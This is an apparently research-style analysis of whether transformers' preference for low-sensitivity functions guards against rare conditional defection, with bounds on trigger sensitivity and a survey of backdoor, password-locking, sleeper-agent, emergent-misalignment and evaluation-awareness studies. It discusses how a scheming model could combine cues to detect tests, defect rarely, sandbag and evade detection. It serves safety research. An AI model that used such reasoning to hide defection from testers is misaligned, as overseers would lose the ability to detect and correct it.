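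The two bounds leave this range for triggers on 1,000 bits:

| Defection rate *p* | Lowest possible *s*(*t*) | Upper limit 2*pn* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 2 |
| One in a million | 0.00004 | 0.002 |

Some triggers reach the upper limit. For example, a policy could divide the 1,000 bits into 20 groups of 50 and defect when every group contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit of a triggering input makes one group odd and switches the trigger off. The defection rate is about one in a million, and the average sensitivity is 0.0019. That is hundreds of times lower than the sensitivity of copying a single bit, which transformers learn easily. But to recognise this trigger in one pass, a transformer would have to compute 20 parities of 50 bits each, and the experiments described earlier suggest that even one would be hard to learn. Average sensitivity is therefore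 a poor guide to how hard rare triggers are to learn.

Maximum sensitivity does reflect rare triggers. If the intended policy always gives the same answer, a policy that defects on one input in a million must have an input at which at least 20 different flips change its action. For the 20 parities, the number is 1,000. But a tester can observe this only by finding a trigger input or a neighbour of one, which is hard because the trigger is rare.

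### Which triggers the theorems count against

The next table compares triggers on uniformly random strings when the intended policy always gives the same answer. Every trigger except the last depends on a fixed number of cues, however long the string is.

| Trigger | Defection rate | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Must average amplification grow? (Corollary 5) | Must the policy be brittle? (Theorem 6) | Excluded for random weights? (Theorem 4.5) |
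|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single flag | 1/2 | 1 | None | No | No | Yes |
| AND of 10 cues | 1/1,024 | 0.02 | 98.9% | No | No | No |
| Majority of 101 cues | 1/2 | 8.04 | 84.2% | No | No | No |
| Parity of 10 cues | 1/2 | 10 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Parity of all *n* bits | 1/2 | *n* | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the AND of 10 cues, changing a single cue can change the output in only 11 of the 1,024 combinations: the one with all ten cues present and the ten with exactly one missing. For the majority of 101 cues, changing a given cue changes the output only when the other 100 are evenly split, which happens 7.96% of the time. Multiplying this by the 101 cues gives an average sensitivity of 8.04.

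Both of Hahn and Rofin's results constrain only functions whose average sensitivity grows with the length of the string, so they don't constrain a trigger that depends on a fixed number of cues.

Theorem 6 barely constrains even the trigger made of 20 parities. If the trigger's groups grow with the string, its average sensitivity is 2*pn*, which is proportional to *n*, so the theorem applies. But it guarantees a mean squared error of only about 2*p*, or 0.000002. When answers are coded as −1 and +1, even a change of weights that erased the trigger completely would produce an error of only 4*p*. The trigger could therefore be extremely brittle without visibly affecting sharpness averaged over all inputs.

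The theorem by Kövér and colleagues about random weights excludes the single flag and the parity of 10 cues, because neither has an input with sensitivity zero. It allows the AND and the majority of any fixed number of cues greater than one. As with copying the first bit, excluding the single flag matters little at practical input lengths. A defecting agent would also seldom reverse its behaviour on every input that contains the flag. It is more likely to defect when the flag is present and there is something to gain. That condition is an AND, so many inputs have sensitivity zero.

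The parity of 10 cues is hard to learn mainly because the learner must find the relevant inputs, and there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose 10 positions out of 1,000. This obstacle would remain if transformers had no bias toward low sensitivity.

Kövér and colleagues also prove a limit on how many different functions a transformer can compute. If the constant ε in layer normalisation is positive and the outputs must keep a fixed margin, the number of functions available at any length is at most

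$$\Big(1+\frac{C\,\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)}{\xi}\Big)^{M},$$

where *M* is the number of weights, diam(Θ) is the size of the region they lie in, ξ is the margin and *C* is a constant. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the input, while the number of possible triggers explodes with it. Naming an arbitrary set of one in a million 1,000-bit strings takes more than 10<sup>296</sup> bits, far more than any model could store, so nearly all imaginable triggers are out of reach. But naming an AND of ten cues out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. The limit therefore removes triggers that amount to long lists of exceptions and has no bearing on the ones that could plausibly matter. It also counts against arguing that defection is likely because there are so many possible triggers, since a transformer can represent almost none of them.

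### When training never shows the trigger

If the trigger never holds during training, the intended policy and the defecting one fit the data equally well, so the inductive bias determines which one the model learns. A bias toward low sensitivity could then protect against defection. If the intended policy gives the same answer everywhere near the trigger inputs, any exception adds sensitivity, so the least sensitive way to extend the training behaviour is to keep it unchanged on those inputs. Hahn and Rofin's transformers showed this kind of preference when they filled in the missing entries of a random function.

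The strength of the preference depends on *p*. If the condition is a single flag that is off throughout training and on in half of all possible inputs, defection raises average sensitivity by 1. For a one-in-a-million trigger on 1,000 bits, the increase is at most 0.002 and can be as small as 0.00004. By comparison, switching from one fixed answer to copying a single bit raises a policy's average sensitivity by 1. A training process would need an extremely fine-grained preference for low sensitivity to separate two policies that differ by 0.002 or less.

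Existing evidence gives no reason to expect transformers' bias toward low sensitivity to be that precise. Transformers learned sparse parity even though a lookup table of the training strings would have been far less sensitive, so the bias doesn't always favor the function with lower average sensitivity.

Adding some trigger inputs to the training data and rewarding good behaviour on them rules out policies that defect on those inputs, but policies with narrower triggers still fit the data. When *p* is small, a narrower trigger has a lower minimum sensitivity, so among the defecting policies that still fit, a preference for low sensitivity would favour those that defect on the fewest inputs.

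But low sensitivity doesn't make a rare trigger easy to learn, because a model can learn a condition from examples only if some of them meet it. If the trigger holds on one input in a million, a random training set of 30,000 strings has a 97% chance of containing no example of it, and a network that ignores the trigger is right on 99.9999% of inputs. Even an AND of ten cues holds on only about 29 strings in such a set. Someone who deliberately trains a model to defect can add as many trigger examples as needed. Otherwise, a rare defection has to come from the way the model generalises.

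### Detecting a rare departure

A rare trigger has little effect on a policy's average sensitivity, but its rarity can make it easier to detect in other ways. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class. A trigger input is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs. A defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

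If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\big).$$

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, and Θ hides constant factors. To check an input, the defender samples the suspect function's answers on a few ordinary inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. Rare departures from the original function make this easier, because a small sample of ordinary inputs will seldom contain one, so the predictions reflect the original function.

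This result shows why low average sensitivity is a weak kind of simplicity. On *n* bits, the class containing the policy "never delete" and the policies that delete when certain cues are all present has about $2^n$ members, so its VC dimension is at most *n*. With 1,000 bits and ε at one in a million, VC · ε is at most 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. The class of all functions with average sensitivity up to 0.002 is far larger. It includes every function that outputs "no" outside some fixed millionth of the strings, whatever it outputs inside, so its VC dimension is at least 10<sup>295</sup> and the defender can do no better than guess.

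The game is only loosely related to scheming. Christiano and colleagues need the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make defence impossible, but a schemer's opportunities are not random draws from its inputs. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs. Their positive result still shows that whether anyone can detect a rare exception depends on how predictable the rest of the policy is, which average sensitivity doesn't measure.

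### Inputs that are not uniform

All the figures so far assume that every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One objection is that real inputs are distributed very differently, and that many cues change together when a model moves from testing to deployment, so changing a single token would rarely move an input across the boundary.

The effect of uneven inputs depends on how one defines a change. Suppose each bit is on with probability *q*, no more than one half. Ellis and colleagues work with a version of the lower bound for this case,

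$$s_q(t)\ \ge\ \frac pq\,\log_q p,$$

where $s_q$ counts single-bit flips but averages over the uneven inputs. If each cue is present 1% of the time, an AND of three cues defects on one input in a million and has a sensitivity of 0.0003. A single flag that is present once in a million inputs has a sensitivity of 1, because inserting it always changes the action. The 2*pn* limit fails here, since flipping a bit can turn a very common input into a very rare one.

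The same limit holds if the replacements are plausible. If we draw an input from any distribution and resample one part of it conditional on the rest, the altered input follows the same distribution as the original. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell approximated this resampling with a language model. The chance that either input is a trigger input is therefore at most 2*p*, and summed over *n* parts, the two policies' sensitivities again differ by at most 2*pn*. By this measure, the one-in-a-million flag has a sensitivity of about 0.000002.

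The lower bound does not generalize this way. If several cues always change together, the rest of the input determines each of them, so a plausible replacement never changes any of them. A trigger based on those cues can then have a sensitivity of zero even if it is on half the time.

Cues that agree imperfectly have almost the same effect. Suppose 21 cues distinguish tests from deployment, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Tests and deployment are equally common, and the policy defects when at least 11 cues indicate deployment. It then defects on nearly every deployment input. But changing one cue matters only if the other 20 are evenly split, which has a probability of

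$$\binom{20}{10}\,0.9^{10}\,0.1^{10}\approx 0.0000064 .$$

Flipping each of the 21 cues in turn changes the action 0.00014 times on average, compared with 3.7 times if the cues were independent coin tosses. So a policy that defects on half of its inputs can have a lower measured sensitivity than one that defects only when ten independent cues are all present.

The objection is therefore correct, and it weakens the case that a bias toward low sensitivity would protect against defection. How much it weakens the case depends on which inputs the bias responds to. The theorems average over uniform strings, where the vote of 21 cues has a sensitivity of 3.7, and they don't establish whether training on realistic inputs penalises a sensitivity of 3.7 or 0.00014. Changing all 21 cues together would reveal the policy's dependence on them, but that would measure sensitivity to the situation instead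 of to tokens.

### A learned feature for "this is a test"

A pretrained model may already represent whether it is being tested. If it does, the trigger needs only that one feature, and a function of one feature is among the easiest for a transformer to learn. Recognising a test may require a complicated function of the tokens, but the model would already have learned that function during pretraining.

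Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals. He suggests that gradient descent may be able to make a concept guide behaviour by reusing the weights that represent it in the world model, which would add little complexity. The same reasoning seems to apply to a concept that switches behaviour. If a model has a feature that accurately detects tests, then the complexity of a trigger as a function of the text is only a weak reason to think the trigger is hard to learn.

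The same feature also makes defection easier to distinguish from good behaviour. A policy that reverses its action whenever the test feature is off has an extra sensitivity of 1 when sensitivity is measured over features, far more than a rare AND of tokens adds. Whether training favours low sensitivity measured this way is an open question, but if it does, it would disfavour this policy more strongly. If every training input looks like a test, the feature never varies, so the data provide no reason to connect it to the action.

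The feature would also have to be accurate. Suppose a model mistakes a test for a real opportunity 1% of the time. Over 10,000 tests it would defect about 100 times, and its developers would notice. If it waited for three independent signs, each with the same error rate, the expected number of defections would fall to 0.01. Each additional sign makes the trigger a longer AND, and an AND is the least sensitive kind of trigger among those that fire equally rarely. A defector that requires more signs is therefore less sensitive, but it also misses more real opportunities. If each sign is present in only 90% of them, a policy that requires all three will miss about 27%. This is consistent with the earlier finding about noisy inputs, that when the cues in an AND are unreliable enough, the best prediction from them is always "no".

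### Defection inferred from a goal

A schemer, in the sense used in the debate, works out from its situation whether defecting would serve its goal, rather than storing a trigger. In sections 4.4 to 4.7 of his report, Carlsmith divides this extra reasoning into deciding to do well in training, checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, and, for some schemers, undermining their developers in the meantime. The model might store its conclusion about doing well in training, but it may have to keep checking for opportunities. He expects the checking to be hard where people set traps, because a schemer that waits too long gives its developers time to improve their methods, and one that thinks too much about checking may do worse at its tasks.

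This objection undermines the argument from rare examples. A schemer doesn't need to see its opportunities during training, because it can recognise a new one by reasoning, just as a competent agent handles an unfamiliar task. The shortage of trigger examples makes a model unlikely to learn a rare trigger by rote, but it is no reason to expect that the model won't infer one. The objection doesn't affect the 2*pn* bound, which depends only on the policy's actions and not on how it arrives at them.

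Sensitivity also doesn't measure the extra reasoning that a schemer does even on inputs where it behaves well. Carlsmith roughly estimates the size of this effect for a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of those steps, that is about 0.1% of the computation, while a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. But he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to matter beside other differences, such as the length of the scratchpad. The calculation also leaves out the schemer's repeated checks for opportunities to defect.

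The 2*pn* bound is tightest for a schemer that keeps its reasoning inside the network and waits to defect. A schemer that writes its reasoning down might take the same action as a sincere model on all but one input in a million and still write different reasoning on most inputs. If the defection rate is measured on the written reasoning instead of the action, it could be close to 1, and the bound would then allow a large difference in sensitivity. A schemer that undermines its developers while it waits also departs from the intended actions more often. If it does so on 1% of 1,000-bit inputs, the upper limit on the difference rises from 0.002 to 20.

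### The intended policy is sensitive too

The comparison so far has mostly assumed that the intended policy has one fixed answer, but good behaviour rarely does. Whether an agent should delete a file, send a payment or probe a server for weaknesses can depend on one fact, such as whether the owner has authorised it.

Let *a* be 1 if the action is authorised, and let the intended policy act exactly when *a* is 1. The intended policy has an average sensitivity of 1. A policy that always acts has a sensitivity of 0, and so does one that never acts. A preference for low sensitivity would favour both over the intended policy wherever the training data don't rule them out.

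A conditional defector can even match the intended policy exactly. Let *u* be 1 if nobody is watching, and suppose the policy acts when the action is authorised or nobody is watching. On uniform inputs it defects a quarter of the time, whenever *a* is 0 and *u* is 1. The trigger is an AND of two conditions, so its sensitivity is 1. But half the time, flipping *a* changes both the intended action and the trigger, so *c* is one half, and the formula gives

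$$s(g)=1+1-2\cdot\tfrac12=1 .$$

The defecting policy depends on an extra fact, whether anyone is watching, but it doesn't depend on authorisation when nobody is. These two effects cancel, so its average sensitivity is 1, the same as the intended policy's. If the policy defects only when ten independent signs all indicate that nobody is watching, its average sensitivity is 1.009.

The intended policy may also need the features that a defector would use. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete files in a sandbox but not on a customer's machine, so its actions should depend on a feature that detects test environments. Once training has connected that feature to some actions, it is harder to argue that a bias toward low sensitivity would keep the feature from affecting others.

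The measures therefore provide almost no evidence against rare conditional defection, and none in favour of it, because a rare defector's sensitivity is close to the intended policy's, however high or low that is. They are clear evidence against triggers that fire often and depend on a large share of the input, and weak evidence against a trigger based on a common cue that never varied in training and that the intended policy ignores.

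## Language models trained to behave conditionally

Researchers have trained many language models to behave differently when some condition holds, and the results partly test these calculations. If a model's inductive bias works against a condition, the model should need more examples to learn it. The model should also follow the condition less reliably, or learn an easier one that gives wrong answers on inputs near the boundary.

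### Fixed strings

The simplest condition is a fixed string of text. The model behaves normally until the string appears and differently afterwards, a behavior security researchers call a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained transformers with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a certain string into the ordinary training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the string and normal text otherwise. Training with 100 did not produce this behavior. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of examples much more than on their share of the text.

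This fits the 2*pn* bound, which implies that a bias toward low sensitivity would barely hinder a model from learning such a rare condition. But the result would look the same without the bias.

Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a specific string, and it rarely switched after similar strings. They got similar results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful questions only after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of trigger examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Language models can therefore learn a function that is steady on nearly all inputs and very sensitive at a few, as AND is on long strings.

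Models don't always learn the boundary set by the training data. Lelle (2026) reports in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single-author preprint, that small models trained on a fixed phrase often responded to one or a few of its tokens instead of its overall structure. A condition on one token is sparser than a condition on the whole phrase, but it also holds more often, so its average sensitivity on uniform inputs is higher. If the result holds up, these models favoured sparsity over low average sensitivity, as the small transformers did on sparse parity. Testing with similar strings can then make a boundary look more exact than it is, because a string without the token the model relies on will not set off the behaviour, however loosely the model treats the rest of the phrase.

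*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines how an 8-billion-parameter model represents a trigger that makes it change language. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Single features often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but changing many of these had no useful effect on behaviour. Other features did control the switch: suppressing them stopped it, and activating them on ordinary prompts caused it, mainly for French. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes related work in which the attention heads that respond to such a trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. Training in that case mostly had to connect a trigger to components the model already had. A condition's complexity as a function of tokens matters least in this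 situation.

### How firmly a condition holds

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Recovering one ability could also unlock others, even behind different passwords, which suggests that the models had learned something closer to one general switch than a separate rule for each task.

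*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) provides contrary evidence. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the bad behaviour its models showed when triggered could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Souly and colleagues add that its larger models were more likely to keep this behaviour.

The difference probably comes from how well the models already performed on the inputs used in the later training. The password-locked models did badly on those inputs, so every demonstration pushed them to change. A sleeper agent already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so training on such inputs does little to change its behavior when the trigger is present. Still, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

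A test with random noise comes closer to measuring sharpness. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added small random changes to the weights of a password-locked model with 7 billion parameters. Across five random seeds, the model's score on a four-choice test rose when the password was missing and showed no detectable rise when it was present. This may mean that the suppression was more fragile than the ability it hid. But if the locked model started below the 25% expected from guessing, noise that merely scrambled its answers would also raise its score, so the result supports this reading only to the extent that the score rose above 25%.

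### Dates and other facts to infer

A condition can also depend on a fact that the prompt doesn't state, such as the current date. Price and colleagues studied this case in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). To follow a condition like "after a certain date", a model needs some estimate of when it is running.

That estimate may be poor. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) recorded the tense of the next verb when models continued 29 phrases tied to events between 2010 and 2028, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics. A model that recalled each event's date should have used the past tense less for events near or after the end of its training data. The past tense dominated throughout, and more strongly after fine-tuning. A trigger that relied on this kind of recall would probably treat future events as past ones. The test is indirect, though, because people usually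 write about named events in the past tense, and the models may have been copying that pattern.

*Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tests a harmless condition, whether there is still time to act. Among models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, those that failed tended to recommend action regardless of the time. Fine-tuning on 200 varied examples raised accuracy by 12 to 37 percentage points in models that started at 25% to 65%. Some models that had seemed perfect lost 30 to 60 points when the prompt's format changed, so they had probably learned something about the wording instead of the time.

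Two hundred examples produced a partial improvement here, while 250 were enough for a reliable response to a fixed string. The studies' methods differ too much for these numbers to measure how hard each behavior is to learn. Always recommending action is also a failure we would expect from a bias toward low sensitivity. But the paper attributes the failures to pretraining data with too few examples of missed deadlines, which explains them at least as well.

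### Broad contexts

Some conditions cover a whole kind of situation, such as any conversation about code. The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, and the models also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues recount that after this training, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and about 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

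Dubiński and colleagues then studied training methods meant to prevent the problem, either mixing good examples with the bad ones or adding good examples afterwards. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which all the harmful ones were for fish dishes. In others, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the models general questions with and without a cue from the bad examples, such as a mention of fishing or a request to format the answer as code.

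| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% harmful | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
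| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

These models follow the condition much less reliably than models trained on a fixed string, and most of their answers are fine even with the cue. But nobody designed the condition in full. The training data showed bad code in coding tasks and good answers in conversation, and the models extended the bad behaviour to any question that looked like a coding task, including questions about their wishes or history. Making good conversation a tenth of the data was enough to confine nearly all the misaligned answers to prompts with the cue.

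The conditions that trigger a learned behaviour can be very loose. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples of answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all with a distinctive formatting instruction, and 3,000 ordinary examples. They added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that asked for an unexpected character. This technique, called inoculation prompting, makes odd behaviour look requested, so the model is less likely to adopt it in general. After training, when the formatting instruction appeared without the system prompt, most of the models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. With the system prompt restored, they did so almost every time. Prompts that shared only a few words with it, or even asked for the opposite, also triggered the behaviour. With one harmless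 variant of the prompt, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the random seed of the training run.

Whether a small change in wording switches the behaviour off can therefore have little to do with meaning. The models seem to have learned a condition based on a few words or the general form of the prompt, much as Lelle's did. But with a different system prompt, only close copies of it set off the behaviour. Under the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after learning another model's false answers to trivia questions, and 11.6% of the time after learning false answers it had written itself. In the second case, similar and opposite prompts no longer led to misaligned answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training examples cut the rate under the exact prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%, although examples with the reasoning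 removed already cut it to 6.3%.

Some prompts bring out a trait in a model before any fine-tuning, which makes such a condition harder to measure. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore measures how much more a prompt raises the unwanted behaviour than a neutral prompt does, and corrects for the same difference in the original model. In effect, this measures how much fine-tuning added to the model's sensitivity to one chosen change of context. One of the paper's experiments showed no clear new condition once the original model's behaviour was taken into account.

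### Narrow and general solutions

Suppose fine-tuning data consist entirely of risky financial advice. A model can fit them by giving bad advice on every subject or only on finance. The first solution doesn't depend on the subject, so it is less sensitive. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that training tends to produce this more general solution.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution using measures of efficiency and stability. They found that the general solution was much easier to reach, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Efficiency is roughly how far a weight change of a given size lowers the loss, and stability is how well the solution withstands small disturbances of its weights. The solution with the extra condition was less stable, and therefore sharper, which resembles the relation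 between sensitivity and sharpness in Hahn and Rofin's small networks.

Something other than low sensitivity may explain why the bad behaviour spreads across subjects. Dubiński and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found features for a misaligned persona inside language models. If one existing feature produces bad behaviour on every subject, strengthening it may be easier than learning to behave badly only on finance. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test a general behaviour for which the model has no existing feature.

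Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution that training might have missed. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. A run that found a narrow solution should have fitted the training data at least as well as the others while behaving better on general questions. They found no meaningful example of such a run. The largest difference between runs shrank steadily as they asked the models more questions, which would be expected if it were mostly chance. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

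This result comes from only one dataset and one way of varying the training, and nothing in the data favored the narrow solution. Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures did favor it, because the general solution got the good examples wrong. Models trained on those mixtures learned a condition, even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. So the preference for a general solution applies when the data favor neither solution, and a modest amount of contrary data overrides it.

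The preference for general solutions is weaker protection against scheming than it might seem. These experiments compared a general behaviour with one confined to a common subject, so the two solutions differed on a large share of questions. Nobody has shown that training still tends to produce the general solution when the two differ on only one input in a million.

### Recognising a test from many cues

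A trigger of particular interest in the debate on scheming is whether the model is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize this "evaluation awareness". Models can develop it without being deliberately trained to, and recent evidence suggests that larger models often rely on many cues at once to recognize a test.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to judge whether prompts came from a test or from real use. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons were about the prompt's form, such as multiple-choice options or artificial names. In the larger models, that share fell to around 60%, and the models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the question.

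The researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. Even 45% is about nine times what those tokens would contribute if all tokens counted equally.

A signal spread across many tokens isn't necessarily redundant, because changing one of them could still change the verdict. Removing cues gives a better indication of redundancy. Singh and Chaudhary had another model rewrite 200 prompts that the models had confidently judged to be tests, replacing features that suggested a test. This reversed the verdict for 59.5% of prompts in the smaller Phi-3 model and 48.0% in the larger one, so in many cases the remaining cues were evidently enough to sustain the verdict.

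The rest of the prompt can also outweigh an explicit statement. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers told models that they were talking to real users but varied the style of the prompts. Stylistic signs of a test could override the statement, regardless of model family or size. A policy that relied on the model's judgement of whether it was being tested would resemble the vote of 21 cues described earlier.

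In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute notes that some features of a scenario that could make a model suspect a test, such as the task itself, may also occur in real use. If they do, the model will be suspicious there too, and the test remains a fair guide to its behaviour. To check whether they do, the institute compares its scenarios with records of its own staff's everyday use of Claude Code, a coding agent.

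Models may have information about whether they are being tested without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separates the two. At the best layer in every model, this direction correctly ranked a random test question against a random real conversation more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model suspected a test, and the direction poorly predicted which answers did.

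In the two Olmo models, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, the distinction was already present after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example conversations made it clearer, and later stages changed it little. This supports the assumption that much of the trigger a model would need to defect could already be present before it learns to defect.

But a cautious defector would need much higher accuracy than 70%, since even the 1% error rate in the previous section's example would expose it. A single simple direction can reach at least 70%, and a model may do better by combining features or by reasoning.

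Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing a model's activity toward the "test" side made it mention testing more often. This shows that the direction affects what a model writes, but it doesn't show that recognising a test makes the model behave better. They also recount a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

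### Conditions that should be hard to learn

The theory makes its clearest prediction about conditions like parity, but none of these studies trained one, and there seems to be no published attempt in a large language model. Souly and colleagues describe a related question as open: whether more complex behaviour takes more examples to teach.

A test could train models on a harmless behaviour, such as answering in another language. One group would learn to switch languages when a prompt contains most of 20 possible words, and another when it contains an even number of them. Both conditions could hold for about half the prompts, so they would be equally common. If sensitivity matters in pretrained models as it does in small ones, models should need many more examples to learn the even-number condition, or fail to learn it at all when they must answer immediately. Letting them count in writing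 first should remove most of the difficulty. If the two conditions were equally easy to learn without written steps, the small experiments would be a poor guide to pretrained models.

We have some reason to expect a difference. Small transformers needed more than 1,000 examples to learn even a four-bit parity, while large models learned a fixed string from 250. Pretrained models may need fewer examples because they already represent many of the words and patterns a condition could use.

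### Teaching a condition and selecting one

Planting a condition in a model shows that the model can represent it and that training can instil it, but not that training would produce it without being designed to. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, producing gibberish after the string lowered the loss, so the data taught the behaviour directly. Developers would not give a schemer such examples, and the argument about scheming concerns which policy training selects when the data fit both scheming and the intended policy. Researchers also choose conditions that they expect a model to learn, so their many successes are weak evidence of how learnable conditions are in general.

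The number of examples needed is still a rough measure of whatever bias training has to overcome, and for a fixed string that number is small. This rules out the claim that transformers resist all conditional behaviour, but a policy that takes 250 examples to learn may never arise without any.

Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that is closer to ordinary training. Models in a realistic reinforcement learning setup learned to cheat on their tasks and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted when the models worked as agents, with up to 70% of it remaining on some tests. The models' behavior became conditional because the safety training covered only chat-like prompts, though nobody had taught them to behave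 differently in the two settings.

That makes it better evidence that training can select a conditional policy than a planted trigger would be. However, the misbehaviour came from earlier rewards for cheating, and the condition was common enough that a tester could find it by giving the model agentic tasks. The case is not an example of a rare trigger, or of a model that behaves well in order to pursue a goal later.
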